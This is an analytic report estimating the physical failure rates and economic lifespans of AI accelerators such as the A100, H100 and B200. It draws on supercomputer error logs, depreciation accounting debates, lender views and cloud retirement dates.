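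Delta's staff replace a GPU only as the last step in their repair procedure. They first clear the server of jobs and reboot it. If it then fails a health check, they test the GPU further and replace it if necessary. The logs contain 14,821 critical errors on the A100s, about 3,700 for every A100 replaced.

Dividing the replacements by the GPU-years of operation gives the annual rates:

A100: 4 ÷ (448 × 895 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.36%

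H100: 2 ÷ (608 × 146 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.82%

If Delta's GPUs had failed permanently at 9% a year, the rate some people derive from Meta's interruptions, staff would have had to replace about 99 A100s and 22 H100s.

Six replacements are too few to estimate the failure rates precisely. If GPUs fail independently and at a constant rate, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, and the 95% ranges are about 0.1–0.9% a year for the A100s and 0.1–3.0% for the H100s. The estimated rate for the H100s is more than twice that for the A100s, but the difference may be due to chance, because if both types had the same true rate, at least two of the six replacements would be H100s about 30% of the time. Pooling the two types gives a rate of 0.45% a year, with a 95% range of 0.16–0.97%.

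An analyst would need to observe about 96 replacements to estimate a true rate of 0.5% a year to within 0.1 percentage points, which would take roughly 19,000 GPU-years of data. Delta provides about 1,340. An operator with 100,000 GPUs collects 19,000 GPU-years in ten weeks, so the large cloud companies presumably know their own loss rates much better than outsiders do.

Memory errors give a somewhat firmer comparison. Delta's A100s had 34 uncorrectable memory errors in 895 days and its H100s had 24 in 146 days, or 3.2 times as many per GPU for the same operating time. These H100s have 2.4 times as much memory, but they also had about a third more errors per gigabyte. Attempts to replace a bad row failed eight times on the H100s and never on the A100s. The H100's true loss rate may well be higher than the A100's, although two replacements are too few to establish it.

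The study period starts when each system entered operation, so it excludes any GPUs that failed during installation and testing. Cui and colleagues also don't report what became of the six GPUs. If any were repaired, the permanent loss rate was lower than the replacement rate.

### Error logs from larger machines

Data on memory errors are available for much larger fleets. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares logs from Delta and two US government supercomputers, Polaris and Perlmutter. The three systems have 10,693 GPUs in total, all A100s except for 400 A40s on Delta, which are a different design with ordinary graphics memory. The paper also includes older data from Summit, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory supercomputer with V100s, the generation before the A100.

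The table shows double-bit errors, which are uncorrectable. The shares in the last column are recalculated from the counts, because the paper's percentages for Polaris and Summit don't match them.

| System | GPUs | Days logged | Double-bit errors | GPUs affected | Share of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 849 | 388 | 9 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Polaris | 2,240 | 259 | 39,837 | 68 | 3.0% |
| Perlmutter | 7,604 | 326 | 17,926 | 35 | 0.5% |
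| Summit | 28,471 | 1,026 | 1,088 | 124 | 0.4% |

Raw error rates can greatly exaggerate chip losses. Polaris had about 2,500 times as many double-bit errors per GPU per day as Delta, but 39,144 of its 39,837 errors (98%) occurred on a single day in October 2023. The share of GPUs affected differed only about thirteenfold, and 97% of Polaris's GPUs had no double-bit errors.

Correctable errors don't necessarily mean that a GPU is failing, either. Zhu and colleagues found that most GPUs with correctable errors on Delta had them for only one to three weeks, and none had them throughout the year. They advise against concentrating maintenance on the GPUs with the worst histories, because different GPUs have errors at different times. The study doesn't report how many GPUs were replaced, and its logs would miss a GPU that failed for any reason other than a memory fault.

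Summit's records track individual GPUs by serial number. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) covers its 27,756 V100s from January 2020 to May 2022, when most of the GPUs were between one and four years old. Double-bit errors occurred in 112 of them. Of these, 33 had more than one, and operators decommissioned 11 of the 33.

Those 11 GPUs come to about 0.02% of the fleet per year. Even if operators had thrown out all 112 affected GPUs, the rate would have been only 0.17%. Summit evidently lost very few GPUs to double-bit errors, but GPUs also fail in other ways, so neither figure is its total loss rate. The monthly number of these errors stayed roughly level throughout the period, so the memory showed no sign of wearing out by about its fourth year.

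The two papers give different GPU counts for Summit. Zhu and colleagues count 28,471 in its logs over 1,026 days, but the machine holds only 27,756 at a time. If the other 715 were replacements, operators replaced about 0.9% of the GPUs each year. Neither paper explains the difference, and some of the GPUs removed may have been working or repairable. This rough estimate comes from a very large fleet, though, and falls within Delta's range.

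### What a defective batch does

All of these estimates assume that chips fail more or less independently, but the GPUs in Titan, Oak Ridge's previous supercomputer, did not. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that engineers had projected one GPU failure a day. For the first two and a half years they saw about one a week, equivalent to 0.3% of Titan's 18,688 GPUs per year. An analyst studying Titan in early 2015 would have had good reason to expect its GPUs to last a long time.

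Failures began to rise in July 2015. At the peak, when the machine had been in service for three and a half years, an average of 12 nodes, each with one GPU, failed every day. That was 84 times the original rate and equivalent to about 23% a year. These rates count failures rather than GPUs confirmed to be permanently lost, but most GPUs that failed repeatedly at this stage had a real defect.

Oak Ridge, Nvidia and Cray, which built Titan, didn't find the cause until late 2016. It was a manufacturing fault on the card (the failing resistors mentioned earlier), and the GPU chip itself was sound. Technicians couldn't easily repair the part, so they replaced the whole module. By then Nvidia had stopped making this model and hadn't forecast the need for so many spares. Oak Ridge and its suppliers found or manufactured enough to replace 9,500 GPUs, about half of Titan's total, by July 2017.

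Many of those 9,500 GPUs had not failed. Nvidia built a model that used each GPU's age, position and exposure to heat to predict which would fail next, and Oak Ridge removed those most likely to fail. At the height of the problem, the model correctly predicted more than 90% of failures. The data that Min and colleagues analyzed show 4,220 failures in the original batch over Titan's whole life. Even if every one of those failures had led to a replacement by July 2017, they would account for fewer than half of the replaced GPUs. In this case, the replacement rate overstates failures by at least a factor of two, and dead chips by even more.

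The remaining 9,188 original GPUs stayed in service. In a worked example, Zimmer and colleagues assume one failure a day among the newer GPUs and five a day among the older ones, or about 4% and 20% of each group a year. Oak Ridge changed its scheduling so that the largest jobs tended to get newer GPUs and small jobs got the older ones. Those thousands of unreliable GPUs still belonged in an estimate of the national stock.

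Ostrouchov and colleagues analyzed more than 100,000 GPU-years on Titan and found 4,220 failures, an average of roughly 4% a year over the machine's life. The fleet's failure rate was rarely close to that average.

Their survival curves show that GPUs lasted longer where cooling was better. Based on these curves, Goedecke writes in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that over 95% of the GPUs in the coolest cages survived three years. After six years, more than 90% of the GPUs in the best positions in those cages had survived, and more than 60% of those in the worst, equivalent to average losses of less than 2% and 8% a year.

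These curves probably overstate survival somewhat. A survival analysis normally assumes that GPUs removed before they failed would have failed at the same rate as similar GPUs left in place. But Oak Ridge deliberately removed the GPUs most likely to fail, so those left in place were more reliable than average. Goedecke notes the issue of early replacement but didn't look into how the study handles it.

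A shared defect also breaks the usual statistical assumption that chips fail independently. If a million chips each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, about 10,000 will fail, give or take only about 200. If the same million share a weak part, the loss could be a few thousand one year and 200,000 the next, and having more chips doesn't average out the risk. A country that relies on a few designs is the most exposed. China, for example, bought an estimated 1.5 million H20s, though these may contain parts from several suppliers and production runs, in which case a bad resistor or memory stack would affect only some of them.

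### Blackwell, TPUs and Ascend

The evidence on newer Nvidia chips is thin and conflicting. *GPU Useful Life*, an anonymous collection of notes, attributes to the analyst Dylan Patel a claim that 15% of deployed Blackwell GPUs have to go back to the manufacturer. The notes describe these as early failures that testing can screen out. The figure is second-hand and counts returned GPUs, which may be repairable. If the manufacturer sends a new GPU in exchange, the country's stock doesn't shrink, even if the old one is scrapped. The replacement may not appear in sales data, because the customer doesn't pay for it.

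Lablup's cluster of 504 B200s, described in the last section, offers a rough check. If the one GPU replacement that the company describes in detail was the only one in the 55 days, the annual replacement rate was 1.3%. With only one event, the 95% range is 0.03% to about 7%. Even the top of that range is well below 15%, but the cluster was already running when the period began, and installers may have sent back the worst units before then.

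Goedecke cites Google's public statement that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at "100% utilization". This shows that a TPU can last eight years under heavy use, but a loss rate can't be calculated without knowing how many TPUs of the same age have failed. Goedecke also cites an anonymous Hacker News comment about a university GPU cluster in which less than 20% of the GPUs failed in six years, or under 4% a year. It is unclear whether "failure" meant that a GPU was permanently lost or that it was later repaired.

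None of the rates above comes from Huawei's Ascend chips. Applying them to China's domestic accelerators means assuming that Huawei's packages, boards and memory are about as reliable as Nvidia's. That may be right, but an estimate of Ascend's loss rate should have a wider range, particularly at the upper end.

### Do supercomputer results apply to AI clusters?

Delta's GPUs were used fairly lightly. Average utilization was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, while *GPU Useful Life* gives more than 80% for the A100s in Meta's research clusters. About three quarters of Delta's jobs ran on a single GPU. Machine learning accounted for only about a quarter of the GPU-hours, judging by job names and software.

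Data from Summit provide one estimate of how much heavier use matters. Oles and colleagues compared 166 double-bit errors on Summit's GPUs with about 50,000 randomly chosen moments. The current job was using the GPU in 94 of the 166 errors (57%), compared with about 44% of the random moments, so a busy GPU was about 1.6 times as likely as an unused one to have an error. If permanent faults followed the same pattern, going from half-time to full-time use would raise losses by only about a quarter.

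That calculation captures only the immediate effect of load. Oles and colleagues also found that GPUs used more heavily over their lifetimes were more prone to later memory errors, a sign of accumulated wear. If the threefold difference in GPU swaps between Meta's two research clusters came from their workloads, it suggests a larger effect.

Scaling up Delta's pooled rate of 0.45% by these two factors gives about 0.6% to 1.3% a year for an AI cluster in constant use. Summit's possible 0.9% lies in the middle of that range.

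The effect of temperature is less clear. Zhu and colleagues found at most a weak correlation between memory errors and temperature, and Oles and colleagues found no significant effect on Summit, but heat was the main predictor of failure on Titan. These results don't necessarily conflict. Titan was air-cooled and had a part that heat destroyed. The three supercomputers in the newer study are liquid-cooled, with average GPU temperatures between 29 and 38°C, a range too narrow and mild to show what happens in a poorly cooled data center. Memory errors may also be a poor measure of heat damage, since heat ages solder, resistors and transistors too.

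Changes in power may matter more than steady heat. On Summit, a GPU's power draw varied by an average of 33 watts more in the 15 minutes before an error than at other times. AI training jobs that stop and restart also cause large power swings, and newer GPUs draw more power. This is a reason not to treat Delta's 0.36% as typical of a large training cluster, although the comparison can't be used to calculate a loss rate.

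### A range for the permanent loss rate

For accelerators in their first four years, 1% a year is a reasonable central estimate, with a range from 0.3% to 3%. The low end is slightly below the A100 replacement rate on Delta. The central figure fits both Summit and the Delta results after scaling for heavier use. The high end is the top of Delta's 95% range for H100s and happens to be close to the 3.2% interruption rate derived from Meta's run on 32,000 GPUs.

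The failure rate may well be higher in the first year than in the next three, because weak units fail early. But the data are too sparse to support a separate rate for the first year, and manufacturers are likely to replace many of the units that fail then.

From the fifth year on, the central estimate is that 2% of chips are lost each year, with a range of 0.5% to 5%. This is based on Titan's best-cooled GPUs, which lost roughly 2% a year between their third and sixth years, and the anonymous university cluster, which lost less than 4% a year on average. The range is mostly a judgment, and it allows for wear that nobody has yet been able to observe in an H100.

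| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss per year, years 1–4 | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Permanent loss per year, years 5–7 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Cohort still working after 4 years | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Cohort still working after 7 years | 97% | 90% | 76% |

At a constant 9% a year, only 52% would be left after seven years.

The table doesn't cover a defect like Titan's. Losses from such a defect would fall on one design within a year or two, so a separate scenario would represent them better than a slightly higher annual rate for every chip. In that scenario, a country could lose between a fifth and a half of its chips of one design. The lower figure is the share of Titan's original batch with a recorded failure, and the upper is the share of the machine that Oak Ridge replaced. Any probability given to this scenario would be a guess. Of the five supercomputers discussed here,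 only Titan is known to have had a defect on this scale, but even that may overstate how common such defects are, because researchers have more reason to write about a machine when its GPUs keep failing.

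## Why do some say three years and others six?

If about 1% of accelerators fail permanently each year, roughly 97% still work after three years. Yet some well-known investors say that an AI chip lasts only two or three years. The companies that own the chips mostly say five or six, and Nvidia has recently talked of ten. They are mainly arguing about whether technology companies overstate their profits by the way they account for the cost of their chips, rather than about when chips break.

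### One chip in the accounts

The accounting life that a company chooses for a chip determines the depreciation expense it reports each year. Under the straight-line method, which most large cloud companies use for servers, the expense is the same every year. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, for which annual depreciation is $13,333 over three years or $6,667 over six.

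A company that chooses six years therefore reports $6,667 more profit per chip in each of the first three years, and $6,667 less in each of the next three. It charges $40,000 in total either way. If the company buys 1,000 chips every year, the choice no longer affects its annual profit from the sixth year on, because it then charges $40 million a year under both schedules.

The choice matters a great deal while purchases are growing. Suppose the company buys 1,000 chips in the first year, 2,000 in the second and 4,000 in the third. Its depreciation charge in the third year is $93 million on the three-year schedule and $47 million on the six-year one. AI companies' purchases have been growing like this for several years, so a technical estimate in their accounts has become a public controversy.

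### The lives that companies use

American accounting rules don't set a useful life for servers. Each company estimates how long it will use its equipment and must be able to support the estimate, as National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) explains. Two companies with similar hardware can legitimately choose different estimates because they may run different workloads or cool their machines differently.

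| Company | Accounting life of servers | Last change by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | Raised from 4 in January 2023 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Raised from 4 in July 2022 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | Raised from 5 in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 years for some servers, 6 for others | Cut from 6 to 5 for some servers in January 2025 |
| Oracle | 6 years | Raised from 5 in June 2024 |
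| CoreWeave | 6 years | Six-year life since 2023 |

Most of these changes lengthened the schedule. Microsoft attributed its increase to better software and advances in technology, while Alphabet and Oracle cited internal reviews. In January 2025, Amazon shortened the useful life of some servers because technology was developing faster, particularly in AI, while Meta extended that of most of its servers and network equipment after its own review. According to figures Hudson Labs took from Meta's filings, the extension reduced Meta's depreciation by $2.92 billion in 2025 and raised its net income by $2.59 billion. The estimate covers only equipment already in service at the end of 2024, so the full benefit was probably larger.

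In July 2026, Microsoft told investors that it was extending the useful life of its data centers and office buildings from 15 to 25 years. The change did not apply to the chips inside. In April, Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, had put the useful life of the GPUs and other hardware of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at roughly five or six years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave the same range in his latest letter to shareholders.

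All these figures apply to broad classes of equipment. Meta's 5.5 years can cover both GPU servers and servers with only ordinary processors, so it is hard to tell how long Meta expects the GPUs themselves to last.

### The case for two or three years

The best-known critic is Michael Burry, the investor famous for predicting the American housing collapse of 2008. Roytburg (2025), in *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*, reported Burry's estimate that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. By his figures, this would inflate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta. Burry thinks companies really replace their hardware every two to three years.

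Burry's total comes to about $59 billion a year. The Economist had made a similar calculation in September 2025 for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. It found that a three-year schedule would reduce their combined annual pre-tax profits by $26 billion, or about 8%, and that a two-year schedule would double the reduction. Burry's figure is probably higher mainly because it covers later years, when the companies would own far more chips.

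Burry called the longer schedules a common form of fraud. The National Law Review article disputes this because the accounting rules treat a new useful life as a revised estimate, not as the correction of an error. An honest revision is therefore not legally fraud, but the new estimate can still be too long.

Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy also considers two or three years realistic. He told AFP that wear and tear, combined with obsolescence, makes six years "hard to sustain". The argument from wear is weak. Even if Meta's 9% interruption rate were a rate of permanent loss, about 75% of chips would survive three years, and evidence from replacements suggests far more do.

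Obsolescence is a better reason for the shorter estimate. Less than a year after launching Blackwell, Nvidia announced that its successor, Rubin, would arrive in 2026 with 7.5 times the performance. Gil Luria, an analyst at the financial firm D.A. Davidson, told AFP that at this pace chips lose 85–90% of their market value within three to four years.

A company can account for a steep early fall in price and still keep a six-year life, by charging more of the cost in the early years. Some of the argument about how long chips last is about how to spread the cost over those years. Under one common method, the company charges a third of the remaining value each year. For the $40,000 chip, this gives $13,333 in the first year, the same as a three-year straight-line schedule, then $8,889 and $5,926. After three years the company has charged 70% of the cost, leaving 30% on the books, compared with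 50% charged under the six-year straight-line method.

Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates puts a chip's economic life at about three years. According to Tully, Brightman calculates that an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth. Brightman accepts that the hardware can physically run much longer.

Brightman considers a chip obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its operating costs, the cost of capital and a share of the purchase price. But an owner deciding whether to switch off a chip has already paid for it. If the $4,400 loss includes $6,667 of depreciation, as it would for the $40,000 chip on a six-year schedule, the chip still brings in about $2,270 more than it costs to run and finance, and switching it off would leave the owner worse off. Brightman's result suggests that the H100 was a poor investment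 by its fourth year, but it doesn't show that owners should switch it off.

An owner might still unplug an older chip to free up electricity for a newer one. Brightman gives this as the reason hardware becomes obsolete so quickly, since each generation does much more computation per watt and the large cloud companies are short of power. This is a stronger argument than the one based on profit figures, but it applies only where power is scarce and the owner can get newer chips.

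Brightman also says that only about a third of the companies' spending adds capacity, while the rest maintains it. He expects the industry to invest $650 billion in 2026, so about $430 billion would go to maintenance, well above the $250 billion the industry invested in all of 2024. Companies are unlikely to be throwing away and replacing that much equipment. The figure makes more sense as an estimate of the value existing chips lose when better ones appear.

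Richard Jarc, an analyst at Uncovered Alpha, estimates an even shorter economic life of one or two years. When people point out that customers still want the H100, he replies that investors are subsidizing computing and keeping its price artificially low, according to Roytburg. If he is right, demand for old chips could fall sharply when the subsidies end. The chips would still work, and owners might then use some of them for less valuable work.

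### The unnamed architect

A separate claim that GPUs last "one to three years" does seem to be about physical failure. It goes back to 2024, when the investor account @techfund quoted someone described as a "GenAI principal architect at Alphabet". According to this person, cloud companies use their GPUs 60–70% of the time, and at that rate a GPU typically survives one or two years, or three at most. Shilov repeated the claim in Tom's Hardware but couldn't verify who the architect was. He still thought it had merit, because a modern data-center GPU draws 700 watts or more, which stresses the silicon.

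A calculation in the same article conflicts with the architect's claim. Shilov used Meta's interruptions to estimate that 27% of the GPUs would fail within three years, which would leave 73% working at an age that the architect says none should reach.

The claim also implies much heavier losses than Delta had. If half of all GPUs died within two years, and the risk stayed constant, operators would lose about 29% of them each year. Delta's staff would have had to replace more than 400 GPUs instead of six. Delta's GPUs were busy less of the time than the architect's 60–70%, but that difference is far too small to explain so few replacements. Google, the architect's supposed employer, still runs eight-year-old TPUs, which is also evidence against the claim, although TPUs are a different design.

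The architect may have meant how long a GPU stays in its first use before the operator replaces it with a newer one. That would be easier to believe, but nobody can check it because the source is anonymous. The claim is almost no help in estimating how many chips still work.

### The case for six years or more

Nvidia replied to the critics in November 2025 that its customers consistently depreciate GPUs over four to six years, based on how long the chips last and how heavily they are used, according to the National Law Review article. The argument is partly circular, because the critics' complaint was that customers use such schedules. Data on how long the chips stay in use would be better evidence, but Nvidia's customers publish little of it.

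Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has since gone further. In October 2026, while promoting loans secured by chips, he put the chips' productive life at seven to eight years, compared with the four that most lenders assume, according to *Nvidia AI Chips Pitched as Collateral in SpaceX Debt Deal* (Blake, 2026). He had suggested almost the opposite in March 2025, while promoting a new chip. AFP reported him as suggesting that there were few circumstances in which the older Hopper generation was "fine" once Blackwell was available. The two statements are compatible if customers don't want to buy new Hopper chips but are happy to keep running those they own.

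The critics have financial interests too. Burry had bet against AI companies. Jim Morrow, a fund manager who agrees with him, told Roytburg that he held no long positions in technology, so he would probably do relatively well if technology shares fell.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued more specifically at the DealBook Summit in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer, according to Rajgopal. Microsoft's results offer some support. In July 2026, the company said that its cloud revenue had grown faster than expected, partly because it was using its existing CPUs and GPUs more efficiently. It also said that customers wanted more computing power than it could supply, and during such a shortage operators can usually find a use for even old chips. Neither fact shows how many years a GPU will remain useful, especially if the shortage ends.

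### Why lenders don't accept Nvidia's number

The disagreement became a practical matter in August 2026, when Nvidia and a group of financiers including Blackstone, Apollo and KKR announced a plan to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Borrowers would use the chips as collateral, much as airlines do with aircraft, so lenders need to know what the chips will be worth several years later.

*Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (Gulf Times, 2026), a Reuters report, described doubts among the bankers and credit managers interviewed for it. Nvidia claims that its most specialized chips can earn revenue for a decade. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, responded that Wall Street was "much more conservative". Nvidia told Reuters that computing power is a "productive, durable and fungible asset" and that its partners assess each deal independently.

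Nvidia had said that in some deals it would guarantee no more than 25% of the residual value, the chips' value at the end of the financing. Suppose a deal assumes that a chip will be worth $10,000 by then, but it sells for $4,000. Nvidia would cover $2,500 of the $6,000 shortfall, and the investors would bear the rest. Three banking sources told Reuters that Nvidia might have to offer guarantees on every deal, or find customers with strong credit ratings whose payments would cover the debt.

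The lenders' caution is weak evidence about whether chips will still work after four years. A lender takes the chips only if the borrower can't pay, which is most likely when demand for AI computing is weak and many other owners are selling too. A bank can therefore reasonably assume a four-year life even if it expects nearly every chip to run for eight.

### Which life each side is talking about

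| Claim | Years | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Burry | 2–3 | Economic life, which he thinks accounts should follow |
| Kshirsagar | 2–3 | Mostly economic life, with some physical wear |
| Brightman | About 3 | Economic life, counting the purchase price as a cost |
| Jarc | 1–2 | Economic life |
| Unnamed architect | 1–3 | Apparently physical life |
| Nvidia, November 2025 | 4–6 | Accounting life, said to reflect actual use |
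| Jassy | 5–6 | Accounting life |
| Most lenders, according to Blake | 4 | Economic life, estimated cautiously |
| Huang, October 2026 | 7–8 | Economic life |
| Nvidia's claim to lenders | 10 | Economic life |

Burry and Nvidia disagree partly about a chip's economic life, which is how long it earns money. But even economic life depends on who owns the chip, as with the A100 that a cloud company sold to a university, so a short estimate and a long one can both be correct.

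Rajgopal distinguishes several ways of valuing a chip that people in this debate tend to mix up. After three years on a six-year schedule, the $40,000 chip has a book value (original cost minus depreciation so far) of $20,000. Suppose it would sell for $8,000, the same computing power would cost $12,000 in new chips, and the owner expects the old chip to bring in another $22,000 after running costs. Then a critic is right that the book value is higher than the resale price, and the owner can still fairly expect the chip to earn back its book value.

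American accounting rules mostly support the owner's position. A company has to write equipment down only if the cash it expects from using and eventually selling the equipment is less than the book value, and it usually applies this test to groups of assets. With a forecast of $22,000, the company would not write the chip down. If the forecast fell to $18,000, it would have to cut the book value from $20,000 to the market price of $8,000 and record the $12,000 loss at once, even though the chip still ran as before.

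Rajgopal also points out that the accounting can be wrong even when old chips still work. Burry's $176 billion figure could therefore be correct even if no accelerators leave the national stock.

### What accounting lives reveal about the stock

An accounting life is weak evidence of how many chips still exist. It reflects how long one company expects to use a broad class of equipment, and the company can change it without adding or retiring any machines. In January 2025, Meta extended the accounting life of most of its servers by half a year and Amazon shortened that of some of its servers by a year, but neither change affected the number of accelerators in the United States.

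Companies also don't start depreciating equipment until they put it into service, and large cloud companies have more than $100 billion in assets still under construction or awaiting use, according to the National Law Review article. Chips in storage are therefore part of the national stock before their accounting life begins. Morrow complained to Roytburg that GPUs worth $35 billion lose $1 billion in depreciation for every month they sit without power. That rate implies a life of about three years, but if the GPUs have never entered service, the loss is in market value and won't yet appear in the accounts as depreciation.

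A chip can keep running after its book value reaches zero, so removing chips from a national estimate at that point can cause a far larger error than ignoring failures altogether. If a country imports 100,000 accelerators at the start of each year for seven years and exports none, counting only those from the last three years gives 300,000, and counting those from the last six gives 600,000. At the central loss rates estimated earlier (1% a year for the first four years and 2% after that), about 667,000 would still work at the end of the seventh year. Counting all 700,000 overstates the working stock by only 5%, while the three-year rule misses more than half of it.

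## When do operators switch off chips that still work?

An operator deciding whether to switch off an old chip doesn't need to look at its book value. The chip is worth running as long as

R > C + O

R is the chip's income per hour and C is its running cost per hour. O is the hourly profit a newer chip would make with the same power and space, after its own running costs and purchase price. If the site has spare power and space, O is zero, since the operator can add new chips without removing old ones. O is also zero if the operator can't get newer chips.

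### An A100 at two sites

In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) reports that A100s rented for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour in September 2026 and puts their running cost at about $0.40 an hour. Electricity is $0.05 of that cost, and the rest is colocation, the charge for space in someone else's data center.

If the site has power to spare, each rented hour brings in $0.62 to $1.18 more than it costs. At the lowest rent, the A100 covers its costs if customers rent it at least 39% of the time. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a company that publishes computing prices, found that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer in September 2026. The $0.40 hourly cost is Zeoli's estimate alone, but even if the true cost were twice as high, the A100 would only need to be rented 78% of the time.

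The A100's rent has fallen by about 18% a year since 2020, when AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charged $4.10. If it keeps falling at that pace, it will reach $0.40 between 2031 and 2033, when the oldest A100s will be 11 to 13 years old. Some owners would keep them on even then, because an owner who has leased the space for several years pays for it either way, and switching the chip off saves only the electricity. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) similarly argues that the lowest rent an owner will accept depends on the alternative, which is often to leave a powered rack unused.

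If the site has no spare power, the operator has to remove five A100s to install two B200s, because a B200 draws about two and a half times as much power as an A100. This example assumes that running costs rise in line with power, so a B200 costs $1.00 an hour to run, and that buying and financing it adds another $2.00. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean report on Ornn's prices, gives a B200 rental price of $6.75 an hour in September 2026. That leaves a profit of $3.75, or $1.50 for each A100 removed. An A100 costs $0.40 an hour to run, so it would have to rent for more than $1.90 to be worth keeping. It rents for $1.58 at most, so the operator should replace it.

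As the table shows, the result depends heavily on the B200's rent, which rose steeply in 2026. CFi.CN's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from June, described an increase from $2.63 to $5.10. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the price at $9.52 by late November. These figures come from different price series.

| B200 rent per hour | B200 profit per A100 removed | Rent an A100 needs to keep its place |
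|---|---|---|
| $2.63 | none | $0.40 |
| $5.10 | $0.84 | $1.24 |
| $6.75 | $1.50 | $1.90 |
| $9.52 | $2.61 | $3.01 |

At $2.63, nobody would buy a B200 to replace working A100s, but at $5.10, the operator would replace only the A100s that earn least.

The example leaves out the cost of rebuilding. Cape Fear Advisors note that operators rarely move installed racks, and a hall designed for A100s may lack the cooling that Blackwell racks need. Operators also lose income during the work, which makes replacement less attractive.

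Oak Ridge switched off its Titan supercomputer in 2019 although it still worked. Goedecke writes that the laboratory could have kept it running, but that the money and maintenance effort were better spent on its successor, Summit.

### When cloud companies withdrew older chips

Cloud companies warn customers before they stop renting out a type of chip, so their notices give firm dates. The companies also have little reason to exaggerate a chip's age in these notices. The table covers three Nvidia designs that came before the A100.

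| Chip | Launched | Cloud | Withdrawn | Age of the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | late 2014 | Microsoft | around 1 September 2023 | nearly 9 years |
| K80 | late 2014 | Google | May 2024 | 9½ years |
| P100 | 2016 | Microsoft | September 2023 | about 7 years |
| P100 | 2016 | Google | September 2026 | about 10 years |
| V100 | May 2017 | Microsoft, most regions | September 2025 | about 8 years |

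The chips had been in service for less time than these ages suggest. The K80 was nearly two years old when AWS began offering it in 2016, according to AIwire's *AWS Beats Azure to K80 General Availability* (2016). Google opened its K80s to customers in February 2017 and its P100s that September, according to AIwire's *Google Joins Rush to Nvidia Cloud GPUs* (2017). Google Cloud therefore rented out K80s for about seven years and P100s for about nine. These figures are upper limits for any one chip, since Google may have bought some of them later.

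Two companies in the same country can retire the same design years apart. Microsoft withdrew its P100s three years before Google did, even after postponing the date by a year, according to Microsoft's *Migrate your NCv2 series virtual machines by September 6, 2023*. Google has rented out V100s since 2018 (AIwire, *Google Is Latest ‘Big Three’ Cloud Provider to Offer V100 GPUs*, 2018). Google's list of planned shutdowns doesn't include the V100, though it plans to withdraw two smaller chips, the P4 and T4, in August 2027.

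A withdrawal date is the day the last customers lose access. The company may have removed most of its chips of that type years earlier, or it may keep some for its own use afterward. The dates show that some chips were still worth running after seven to nine years, but they don't give the age at which a typical chip was switched off.

Zeoli writes that none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working. The companies' explanations mostly support this. Google Cloud withdrew the K80 after Nvidia announced that it would stop supporting it. Microsoft pointed out that performance typically more than doubles with each generation, but it also wanted to keep its service reliable, so rising failure rates may have contributed.

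A chip still works after its software support ends. Nvidia removed the V100 from the latest version of its enterprise software in May 2026, according to its *End of Life Notices*, but an older version still supports the chip. A cloud company with business customers may not want to depend on old software, while a university laboratory might not mind.

### Old chips still in use

No large cloud company appears to have withdrawn the A100 yet. At a conference in February 2026, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that AWS had retired no A100s except those that failed, "'Cause there's still demand for it", according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman said space data centers likely to take longer* reports a second exception, for servers at the end of their life. This weakens his claim, because AWS itself decides when a server has reached that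 point.

AWS's price list shows that it was still renting out A100s in mid-2025. The company cut the price of its A100 servers by up to 33% (*Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances accelerated by NVIDIA*, 2025). Shekhar (2025), a support moderator at Microsoft, told a customer that the company had announced no plan to retire its A100s.

AWS's oldest A100s were under six years old when Garman made his statement, and he said in the same interview that servers last five to six years. AWS had therefore kept its A100s for about as long as it would normally expect to keep a server, which makes the statement less remarkable. Goedecke suggests that AWS might also be replacing failed A100s from a stockpile of unused ones, though he thinks executives seldom lie outright about concrete technical facts.

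Some customers use the A100 even though they could afford newer chips. Designers of newer chips have given up some numerical precision to run AI faster, and Garman said some customers who run scientific calculations can't move to Blackwell for that reason. The A100 can also be the cheapest choice for AI work. Ornn calculated the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, a freely available language model, on rented chips in constant use. A million output tokens (word fragments) cost $0.12 on an A100, $0.15 on a B200 and $0.27 on an H100. However, the A100 and H100 figures come from different test setups, and the B200 was clearly cheapest for a model that uses all its parameters at every step.

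In August 2026 CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, announced an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after Nvidia launched the design. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes this as nine years after deployment. But Nvidia made A100s until 2024, according to Goedecke, so some of the chips in the contract could be only five years old when it ends. The news reports don't give the number of chips the contract covers.

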